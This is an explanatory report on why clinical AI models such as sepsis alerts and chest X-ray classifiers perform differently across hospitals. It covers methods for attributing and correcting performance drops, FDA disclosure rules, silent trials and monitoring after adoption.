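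Sepsis-3 identifies sepsis from timestamped measurements and orders. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. The patient's score for organ failure, on a standard scale, also had to rise by at least two points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. These rules make hospitals more comparable, but they still depend on clinicians' decisions. If a patient with sepsis never receives both a culture and antibiotics, the rules classify the patient as not having sepsis, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that automated Sepsis-3 labels do not always match doctors' reviews of the records.

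Published results for version 1 vary with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.83 from a test that used billing codes, 0.77 from one that used Sepsis-3, and 0.63 from the Michigan test, which used a definition derived from Medicare's quality rules. The tests were at different hospitals, so the variation can't all be attributed to the definition.

Their own study of version 2 removes that difficulty by applying three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters:

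| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC, all encounters | AUROC, admissions after an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| CDC | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Medicare-based | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A hospital that switched from Sepsis-3 to the Medicare-based definition would count fewer than half as many cases, and the overall AUROC would rise with the same model and patients. For patients admitted after an operation, the model looks excellent or barely useful depending on the definition, although the Medicare-based figure for this group comes from only 55 cases.

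Billing codes were not among the three, so the study does not measure their effect. A simple formula shows how random labelling errors of any origin affect the AUROC. Suppose a share a of the patients labelled as having the condition do not have it, and a share b of those labelled as free of it do. If mislabelled patients score like others with the same true status, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

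If the true AUROC is 0.86, random errors in 30% of the positive labels and 1% of the negative labels would reduce the measured AUROC to 0.75. Real errors are rarely completely random. If coders tend to miss mild cases, for example, the cases they do record are easier to recognise, and the measured AUROC can be too high.

### Why Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia

Sicker patients and more liberal labelling could both have contributed to the 28-fold difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai (34.2%) and NIH (1.2%).

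The hospitals X-rayed different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the average patient was 63 years old, compared with 47 at NIH. Zech and colleagues did not know what proportion of NIH patients were outpatients, but they believed it was substantial because NIH's pneumonia rate was close to the rate at Indiana, where all the patients were outpatients.

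The labelling methods differed too. At Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and used them to develop software that labelled the rest. They counted an image as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility consistent with the image. NIH's labels came from different software that used handwritten rules, and Indiana's came from curators who read the reports. A report that said "cannot exclude pneumonia" could therefore have counted as pneumonia at one hospital but not at another. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis.

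Fluid around the lungs, which is less open to interpretation than pneumonia, was about four times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH (46.1% against 11.9%), which fits a sicker population. The gap for pneumonia was much larger, which suggests that labelling added to it. But lung nodules were less common at Mount Sinai (1.3% against 5.6%), so neither sicker patients nor generous labelling raised every rate. Even among Mount Sinai's emergency patients with portable X-rays, 32.8% had a pneumonia label, so the large number of ward patients cannot account for most of the pneumonia gap.

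Nobody applied both labelling methods to the same reports, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to labelling. A model's calibration errors at one of these hospitals could reflect the patients' actual risks, the labels or both.

### Dividing a performance drop among its causes

Several methods try to estimate how much each cause contributed to a drop in performance. For patient mix, the simplest is the case-mix-corrected AUROC, which is the AUROC the model would get at the new hospital if its predicted risks were correct. Researchers calculate it by treating each patient's predicted risk as their true probability of having the condition.

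Of the 1,000 hypothetical patients in the first section, 700 had a predicted risk of 2%, 160 had 10% and 140 had 50%. The AUROC was 0.86. Suppose another hospital has 300, 640 and 60 patients in these groups. The predicted number of cases is again 100, but the AUROC corrected for patient mix is 0.72. If the observed AUROC is 0.65, patient mix accounts for 0.14 of the 0.21 drop and something else accounts for the remaining 0.07.

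This calculation fails when the predicted risks are badly wrong. A model that exaggerates the differences between patients makes the new hospital's patients look easier to separate than they are, so the corrected AUROC is too high. The method also needs risks expressed as probabilities, so researchers must convert a score like Epic's before using it.

Other methods use an average error per patient, such as the error rate, rather than the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. Suppose 20% of patients at a model's training hospital are unstable, and the model misclassifies 20% of them and 5% of stable patients, for an overall error rate of 8%. At a new hospital, half the patients are unstable, and the model misclassifies 30% of them and 5% of stable patients, for an overall error rate of 17.5%. Part of the 9.5-point rise comes from the larger share of unstable patients, and part from the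 model doing worse on them.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula for splitting the rise:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error, 0 is the training hospital and 1 is the new one. E₀ and E₁ are averages over each hospital's patients, and Z₀ and Z₁ are each hospital's error rates by type of patient. With the new hospital's patients but the training hospital's error rates, the overall rate would be 12.5%. The change in patients therefore accounts for 4.5 points, and the change in error rates for the other 5.

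The split depends on which change is counted first, however. With the old patients and the new error rates, the overall error rate would be 10%. Counted in this order, the change in error rates accounts for only 2 points and the change in patients for 7.5. The two changes reinforce each other because the model got worse only for the patients who became more common.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares error rates only over a shared group, which gives most weight to patients who are common at both hospitals. If p and q are the shares of a type of patient at the two hospitals, its weight is proportional to pq / (p + q). In the example, the shared group is 68% stable and 32% unstable. Its error rate is 9.76% with the old hospital's rates and 12.93% with the new hospital's, so the changed error rates account for 3.2 points. The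 rest comes from the change in patient mix, first from the old hospital to the shared group and then from the shared group to the new hospital.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. They introduce the changes in every possible order and average each change's contribution across those orders.

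| Method | Points due to different patients | Points due to different error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, patients first | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Standard formula, error rates first | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Shared group | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Shapley values | 6.0 | 3.5 |

All four rows describe the same rise, with no statistical uncertainty. A published statement that patient mix caused half of a drop therefore needs to name the method used to calculate that share.

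In practice there are too many types of patient to count, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which hospital each patient came from, and give the most weight to patients whose hospital is hard to predict. They tested the method on a model that used census data to predict whether people had a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, an unrecorded difference in illness severity between two hospitals could make it look as though the disease itself behaved differently.

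Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between such hospitals, so the researchers increased the age difference by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was worse by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages, and adding older patients to the training data shrank the gap by 36.6%. Because the researchers created part of the age difference, the result shows that the method can detect a known cause, but not how much age contributes to the gap between real hospitals.

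They also tested the method on Camelyon17, training a simple classifier at each hospital in turn. The method attributed most of the drops in accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in how images relate to labels, which fits the evidence on staining and scanners.

That analysis assumed that the image determines the label, since pathologists label what they see. Van Amsterdam would assume the reverse for a similar task, detecting a stroke on a brain scan, because the disease produces the image. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same drop in performance has a different cause depending on which variable influences the other, and data alone generally can't show which direction is right. Their method also assumes that researchers have recorded every relevant variable, that the causes can change independently, and that the training data cover everything found at the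 new hospital.

The last condition is hard to meet with images. Networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so hardly any images have an uncertain origin, which leaves almost no data for a comparison over shared patients. Researchers can compare summaries of the images instead, but the result depends on what information the summaries preserve.

Inconsistent labels remain a problem for all of these methods. If one hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes and another uses the Sepsis-3 criteria, the relation between inputs and outcome differs between them, just as it would if the disease itself differed. To separate the two effects, researchers have to apply both definitions to the same patients.

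## What training on more hospitals and local adjustment achieve

Developers and hospitals can try to close a performance gap without knowing exactly what caused it. Developers can train on data from more hospitals, or use a training method that discourages the model from relying on differences between hospitals. A hospital can then adjust the finished model to its own patients. Each of these steps can raise the average score without improving results at the hospital where the model performs worst.

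### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays: the NIH images, MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. They treated each collection as a hospital. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on a single collection and a second model on that collection plus another. They then tested both models on new patients from both collections.

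They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and those without the condition at each hospital, and reported the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. This worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the two hospitals' sensitivities and specificities, so a good result at one hospital does not offset a bad one at the other.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the enlarged training set resembled the test patients more closely. Compton and colleagues attribute this to the hospital shortcut. In their data, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images and 1.3% of NIH images. A model that uses the shortcut does better on MIMIC patients who have pneumonia and NIH patients who do not. It does worse on the other two groups and becomes more likely to miss pneumonia in NIH patients.

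In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose among the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell among the rest. If the model had only become more reluctant to flag patients, sensitivity would instead have fallen and specificity risen at both hospitals. The site signature was also easy to find, since a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

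Adding a second hospital's data almost always helped models that detect an enlarged heart, but it often harmed pneumonia models. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from the shortcut. Results also tended to be worse when the condition was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

But worst-group accuracy depends on the alert threshold. For pneumonia, the median was only 16%, probably because the models flagged too few of the patients who had it. A separate threshold for each hospital might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

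Zech and colleagues found that internal and external scores were almost equal when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. Compton and colleagues tried equalizing prevalence as a remedy, discarding images without the condition from the hospital where it was rarer until the rates matched. They also repeated the comparisons while keeping the total number of images the same as in the original collection.

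| Training data | Comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell below that of the single-hospital model |
|---|---|
| Second hospital added | 43% |
| Second hospital added, total size unchanged | 51% |
| Second hospital added, equal prevalence | 27% |
| Second hospital added, equal prevalence, total size unchanged | 16% |

Balancing helped in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had done harm, but the single-hospital model was still better in 14 of the 47. In 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had helped, balancing reduced worst-group accuracy. Balancing can also require discarding data. Matching NIH to MIMIC's pneumonia prevalence would mean losing about four in five NIH images.

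Equal prevalence across hospitals doesn't always make the shortcut useless during training, either. It removes the association between hospital and label in the training set as a whole, but the association can persist among images that the network represents similarly.

### Hospitals that supplied no training data

Compton and colleagues trained models on data from two hospitals and tested them on patients from those same hospitals. But a hospital that buys a model has usually supplied none of the data used to train it.

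In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They used 311,400 intensive care stays from four datasets: AUMCdb from the Netherlands, HiRID from Switzerland, and MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States. Models trained on one dataset lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when tested on another. Models trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best single-dataset model. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which single dataset would suit it best.

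Training on more hospitals doesn't guarantee an acceptable result at every hospital. For kidney injury, the model trained on the other three datasets had an AUROC of 0.683 on HiRID, while a model trained on HiRID reached about 0.82. The pooled models also frequently overestimated patients' risks. Performance at some hospitals may be worse than these results show, since eICU alone combines data from 208 hospitals.

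In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in the Netherlands when predicting whether patients leaving intensive care would return or die within seven days. At Amsterdam University Medical Center, models from two other hospitals had AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.705, a model trained on those hospitals' pooled data had 0.711, and the local model had 0.765. The pooled model did as well as the local models at the two hospitals that supplied its training data. Including a hospital's own patients in the training data improved predictions there more than adding a second outside hospital did.

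In the most recent multi-hospital comparison, *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million test results from four American health systems to predict, before the laboratory reports, whether an infection would respond to a given antibiotic. Models trained only at Stanford transferred unevenly to the other systems. The largest drop in performance highlighted in the paper was for vancomycin, from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina University Health.

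Models trained on pooled data from all four systems had median AUROCs between 0.691 and 0.715, depending on the system. Adding each patient's system as an input changed the median by less than 0.001. But results for some drugs were weak. For ampicillin in inpatients' blood cultures, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.66 across the four systems, although all of them had supplied training data.

These figures can't show how much pooling improved on the Stanford models. At Mass General Brigham, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the Stanford models on all patients (a median of 18,869 cultures per model) but the pooled models only on patients kept out of training (a median of 3,729). They warn against treating the difference in results as the gain from pooling. They also trained models with each system left out in turn, but report no AUROCs from those runs. *ARMD-Predict* therefore provides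 evidence about hospitals represented in the training data, but little about how well its pooled models rank patients at a new hospital.

### Penalising differences between hospitals

Standard training minimises the average error over all training patients, so large hospitals count for more than small ones. Several methods change this objective. In the formulas below, R_i is the average training error at hospital i, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

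**CORAL** (correlation alignment) minimises

Σ_i R_i + λ Σ_{i<j} (‖m_i − m_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²)

Here m_i and C_i are the average and covariance of the network's internal features for patients at hospital i, so the penalty favors features whose average and covariance are similar across hospitals.

**IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) minimises

Σ_i R_i + λ Σ_i ‖∂R_i(w) / ∂w‖², evaluated at w = 1

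Here w multiplies all the model's scores, and the penalty is zero only when no hospital could reduce its error by scaling the scores up or down.

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises

max_i R_i

It concentrates on whichever training hospital currently has the highest error.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on Camelyon17-WILDS:

| Training method | Mean accuracy at the test hospital | Standard deviation across seeds |
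|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

None of these methods beat standard training. With ten seeds per method, Group DRO's difference from standard training could be due to chance, but CORAL scored 10.8 points lower, a gap more than three times its standard error. One likely reason is that the three training hospitals used the same scanner, so a method that compares them has no examples of how the test hospital's scanner differs. Random colour changes, which add variation absent from the training slides, helped far more in experiments by Tomar and colleagues.

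Rockenschaub and colleagues repeated the exercise with hospital records. They did not test IRM, but they included VREx, a related method that penalises variation in the R_i. The table gives each method's lowest AUROC on any of the four held-out datasets:

| Prediction | Standard | CORAL | VREx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| Kidney injury | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.656 | 0.686 |
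| Sepsis | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.672 | 0.714 |

Group DRO raised the lowest score each time, but by only 0.003 to 0.010. It was significantly better than standard training in two of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, but at the researchers' significance level of 0.1, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, the largest gain in the study, but lowered it on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer with no data from the new hospital couldn't have known whether VREx would help or hurt.

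Group DRO protects the worst-served hospital only among those in the training data. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found no benefit even among those hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, group DRO had a median AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary pooling on the same patients.

There is also a theoretical objection to IRM and similar methods, which look for features whose relation to the label is the same at every hospital. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that such features may not exist if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. Their alternative gives each training hospital its own offset, which raises or lowers all predictions for that hospital. The method estimates how much these offsets vary and averages over that variation to make predictions for a new hospital.

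On held-out Camelyon17 hospitals, this method had higher accuracy than standard training, IRM and two similar methods. The evidence is preliminary because Slavutsky and Blei used a small network with two convolutional layers, reported the accuracies only in a chart, and did not compare their method with CORAL or Group DRO. It is unknown whether the method would improve a modern pathology foundation model.

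### Resetting the alert threshold

The simplest local adjustment changes only the score at which the model raises an alert. The hospital runs the model on its own past patients, finds the threshold that gives the sensitivity or the number of alerts it wants, and checks that threshold on other patients.

Adjusting the threshold locally can correct a shift that affects all scores alike, such as the one between mammography machines from different manufacturers. It doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so AUROC stays the same and any gain in sensitivity lowers specificity. For instance, no threshold at Michigan would have given version 2 of Epic's sepsis model both the sensitivity and the specificity that it had at MetroHealth.

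### Recalibrating intercept and slope

If doctors use the predicted risk itself, a new threshold isn't enough. Recalibration replaces each predicted risk p with a corrected one:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p)

The logit is the log-odds. The intercept a raises or lowers every prediction. A slope b above 1 spreads the predictions out. A slope below 1 pulls them closer together, which corrects a model whose high risks are too high and low risks too low. The hospital estimates a and b by logistic regression on its own patients. As long as b is positive, the patients' risk ranking and the AUROC do not change.

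A hospital that knows only its prevalence can still set the intercept. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues use this formula:

logit(p_local) = logit(p) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here π_train and π_local are the shares of resistant infections in the training data and at the hospital. If they are 20% and 40%, a predicted risk of 30% becomes 53%. The formula assumes that resistant infections differ between hospitals only in how common they are.

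The researchers tested the correction on health systems left out of training. In five comparisons, the local prevalence differed from the training prevalence by at least three percentage points. The correction reduced the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) in four of these five, and the mean error fell from 0.061 to 0.037. Overall, it helped in 15 of the 20 comparisons. But the researchers used the exact prevalence among the test patients, whereas a hospital would have to rely on an estimate from earlier years.

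Recalibration from individual outcomes can have a larger effect. The researchers' Stanford-only models were badly overconfident, and a more flexible form of recalibration reduced their median calibration error at Stanford from 0.32 to 0.014. The 0.014 figure is optimistic because the researchers used the same test patients to choose between the corrected and uncorrected versions.

One correction for a whole hospital can also make things worse for some of its patients. At the Amsterdam hospital, the pooled model of Dam and colleagues predicted an average risk of 8.1%, while the actual rate was 5.9%. Almost all of the excess came from heart surgery patients:

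| Patients in Amsterdam | Predicted risk | Actual rate | Approximate risk after one intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 6.8% | 2.2% | 5% |
| All others | 9.3% | 9.2% | 7% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages. A single intercept would correct the overall average but leave the predicted risk for heart surgery patients at more than twice the actual rate. It would also make previously accurate predictions for everyone else less accurate.

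Separate intercepts for the two groups would avoid this. They could also raise the AUROC, because they change how heart surgery patients rank against the others. The pooled model's AUROC was 0.054 below the local model's over all patients but only about 0.015 below it within each group. By the formula for pooled AUROCs, comparisons within the groups account for less than 0.01 of the overall gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from the pooled model ranking heart surgery patients too high relative to the others, and separate intercepts might close much of it.

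### How many cases these corrections need

The number of local patients with the condition limits how precisely a hospital can make these corrections. In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 patients had the condition and the model's sensitivity was 70%. The table shows the 95% margins of error for a hospital with these numbers and for one with a quarter as many patients.

| Quantity to estimate | 100 cases among 1,000 patients | 25 cases among 250 patients |
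|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a given threshold | ±9 points | ±18 points |
| Intercept, as a factor on the odds | 0.78 to 1.28 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| Slope (ideally 1) | ±0.15 | ±0.31 |

With 25 cases, a hospital could detect that predicted odds were three times too high, as in the radiotherapy cohort described earlier, but it could easily mistake a good slope for a poor one. The slope is even harder to estimate when patients' risks are similar. If the condition is rare, even 100 cases take time to collect. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, that would take about 5,600 encounters.

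### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local patients, and retraining trains it from scratch on local data. Both change the weights the model gives to its inputs, so they can improve how it ranks patients, which raises the AUROC. Neither method can supply information that the hospital doesn't record in time, or separate patients whose available data are nearly identical. If the local labels are inconsistent, the model will learn the inconsistencies.

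Some of the clearest evidence comes from comparing models on the same hospital's patients. Koh and colleagues, for example, raised accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital by 12 points by adding one of its slides to the training data. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) reports on models that predict whether children in hospital will need intensive care. Models built from many institutions' data did substantially worse at a single hospital than in their original test, while models built by the same method from that hospital's own data performed very well. Local training should help more than usual with this task, because where a child receives care depends on local beds, staffing and protocols as well as on illness.

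The benefit of fine-tuning Epic's sepsis model is still unmeasured, because Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of version 2 for comparison. Version 2's advantage over version 1 could come from the new design, the local tuning or both.

Retraining needs far more data than recalibration. Dam and colleagues calculated that retraining their model, which had 52 inputs, required 7,300 to 8,800 patients, depending on how common the outcome was. Either total would include about 520 patients with the outcome, or ten per input. The smallest of their three hospitals, with 20 intensive care beds, contributed about 690 eligible patients a year. It would need more than ten years to collect enough patients for retraining, but about two years to collect 100 with the outcome for recalibration.

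Data that old may no longer describe the hospital. In *ARMD-Predict*, AUROCs were about 0.04 lower when the researchers trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones than when they mixed the periods.

### One general model or many local ones

The main argument for local models is that a model trained on a hospital's own data often performs best there. The sepsis model that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, slightly better than its 0.749 on eICU, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824.

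*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compares intensive care models from a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV, and concludes that outside models or data are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. It also finds that simple models transfer more reliably than complex ones, which often fit local patterns too closely. The first conclusion is probably too strong, because it rests on only two data sources. In the four-dataset study, models trained on all the sources, including the test hospital's, generally did as well as or better than those trained on one.

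Local training can create a problem that a local test won't reveal. For example, a model fine-tuned at Mount Sinai could learn to give higher pneumonia scores to images from the machines used on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. This would improve its performance on new Mount Sinai patients, and the problem would appear only when the hospital replaced or moved the machines. When a model is trained at many hospitals, the details of one hospital's equipment are less useful for prediction, although the model can learn differences between hospitals instead.

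Some local patterns reflect real differences in risk and are not shortcuts in this sense. If a hospital sends patients home early because it has good follow-up care, those patients really do have a lower risk of readmission, and a model used there should account for it. Training rewards a model equally for using either kind of pattern, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart, such as the matched comparisons that Badgeley and colleagues used for hip fractures.

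Many local versions are also harder to evaluate than one general model. A good result for one hospital's tuned copy is weaker evidence about another's, because the two copies have different weights. Each hospital therefore has to pay for testing as well as tuning. Dam and colleagues describe local implementation as time-consuming and costly, and a large academic centre can afford it more easily than a community hospital.

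A hospital with few cases therefore has the most reason to start from a general model and change little. It can reset the threshold, then correct the intercept once it has enough outcome data. Neither change can introduce new shortcuts into the model. A hospital with thousands of suitable patients can try fine-tuning if it also runs the original model on the same later patients for comparison.

A small hospital can also contribute its patients' data to a shared training set. In the Dutch study, the smallest hospital supplied about a third of the pooled data. The pooled model's AUROC there was 0.709, the same as the local model's, and this one model worked as well for the two contributing hospitals as two separate models would have.

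## What evidence exists for each hospital before and after a model is adopted

A hospital can judge whether a model is worth buying or needs adjusting only if it knows how the model performs on patients like its own. In the United States, the first public evidence about a product often appears when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows its sale.

### Tests before sale

For each device it approves, the FDA publishes a summary of the manufacturer's evaluation. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe their 2021 study of these summaries for all 130 AI devices approved between January 2015 and December 2020. For 89 devices, the summaries gave no number of test sites. Manufacturers had tested four of the other 41 at one site, eight at two and 29 at three or more. Some of the 89 may have been tested at multiple sites, but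 a hospital could not have learned this from the summary.

A test at several sites is also of limited use to a hospital if the manufacturer publishes only the pooled score. James Zou, one of the researchers, told MedCity News that disclosures often give a single overall performance number, which can mask weaknesses in particular groups of patients. Many tests were too small to give reliable results for each hospital. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 300 patients came from five hospitals and 10% had the condition, each hospital would contribute an average of six cases.

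To show what a single-site test can miss, Wu and colleagues trained three models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, one each on images from NIH, Stanford Health Care and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and tested each model at all three hospitals. Performance dropped substantially whenever a model was used away from its training hospital. Among Beth Israel's patients, the AUROC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 with the local model, but 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. They attribute the drops to differences in patient demographics, but scanners and labelling methods also differed between the hospitals, so the test cannot rule those out as causes.

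More recent counts cover the type of study, not the number of hospitals. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices approved up to August 2024 and reports that it found no clinical performance study for 24% of them. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the data. HealthDay reports on a count of 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025, of which 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. Just three studies measured outcomes such as death or readmission. Manufacturers may have run prospective tests without registering them, so the true share of devices tested this way could be higher.

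Most of these products reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 510(k) clearance means that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, not that it improves patient outcomes. Clearance also doesn't establish that the device works at every hospital.

### Guidance and disclosure rules

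The FDA's proposed guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft labelled "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are non-binding. Its appendices include an example of a model card (a short standard description of a model and its performance) and show how a manufacturer could add one to the public 510(k) summary. An FDA agenda placed the final version on the agency's B-list, which ranks below its A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even a final version would not oblige manufacturers to publish results for each hospital if its recommendations remained non-binding.

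Software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from FDA review if it meets four criteria, one of which is that it does not analyse medical images. Software that detects pneumonia or tumours in scans therefore cannot qualify, but software that uses entries in patient records might. The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the agency removed a discussion of the urgency of the clinician's decision. Urgency could previously count against an exemption, so the
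 change may make it easier for sepsis alerts to qualify, although each product still has to meet all four criteria.

A separate rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires developers of certified health record software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The article adds, citing Bloomberg Law, that President Trump's repeal of an earlier executive order on AI halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers. The repeal did not by itself cancel the HHS rule, which is a separate instrument. Even when a developer discloses everything, a hospital learns only how the model performed elsewhere.

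### Which hospitals test on their own patients

Nong and colleagues (2025) studied how hospitals evaluate predictive models, using responses from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey (University of Minnesota). About 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested them for bias (Healthcare Dive). Local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that belonged to a health system. Hospitals were also more likely to test models they had built themselves than models supplied with their record system (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

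ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy, published results from the 2024 round of the same survey. The share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%. Of these, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 71% had tested all or most of them. The figures by type of hospital appear to use the stricter standard, because they average out at about 71%:

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Share of users that tested accuracy |
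|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% |
| Customer of the largest record vendor | 90% | 80% |
| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 52% |

From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals in health systems that tested their models' accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals that did so fell from 44% to 41%.

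Independent hospitals test their predictive AI less than system members do, but a smaller share of them use it. Multiplying the columns shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting testing most of it, compared with 21% of system members. Most of these hospitals were system members, because far more of the surveyed hospitals belonged to systems.

The figures for system members may also be too favourable. The survey asked whether someone had evaluated the models using data from "your hospital or health system". A community hospital could answer yes because its parent system had tested a model on pooled data from ten hospitals, even if nobody had looked at the community hospital's own results. The answers are self-reported, usually by the person who knows most about the hospital's software, and only about half of the hospitals responded.

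### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the scores from clinicians. The alerts then cannot influence treatment, and the hospital can compare the hidden scores with what later happened. For a sepsis alert, it would proceed as follows:

1. Connect the model to the live patient records and store every score with the time at which the model produced it. An old database may contain results that were not yet available when a clinician would have needed the prediction.
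2. Before anyone looks at the results, write down the definition of sepsis, the period in which an alert counts as correct, and how to treat patients who had no usable score. Otherwise, staff could pick the choices that make the model look best.
3. Once the outcomes are known, calculate the AUROC, and then the sensitivity, PPV and number of alerts at several thresholds. Repeat this for the main departments, because a hospital's overall score can hide a weak department just as a pooled score can hide a weak hospital.
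4. Compare the results with requirements set in advance, and decide whether to use the model, adjust it and test it again, or reject it.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital runs such a trial for 100 days, with 50 encounters a day. Of the 5,000 patients, 150 develop sepsis.

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients per day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 10.9 | 11% |
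| 35 | 60% | 92% | 4.8 | 19% |
| 50 | 40% | 97% | 2.1 | 29% |

If the hospital's nurses can assess five extra patients a day, it can use a threshold of 35 but not 20. The hospital then has to decide whether a model that misses 40% of sepsis cases is worth having. The 60% sensitivity is based on 150 cases and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the model might miss about 32% to 48% of cases.

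A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would respond to the alerts or patients would benefit. It can also be hard to arrange where staff already rely on an older model. Wong and colleagues write that running both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently would have been ideal but was not feasible because the hospitals in their study depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Monitoring after adoption

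A model's poor performance can go unnoticed in daily use. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model works across a population. To detect poor performance, someone has to collect the results and compare them with a baseline, which a silent trial can supply.

Guan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If the hospital knows its patients' outcomes, it can raise an alarm whenever

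current performance < baseline performance − δ

where δ is the drop it will tolerate. With a baseline AUROC of 0.85 and a δ of 0.05, it would investigate any value below 0.80. If outcomes are not yet available, the hospital can compare the distribution of current scores with an earlier one. A rise in the share of flagged patients from 5% to 9% would then be a reason to investigate, but it could mean that the model has deteriorated, that a laboratory machine has changed or simply that more patients are seriously ill.

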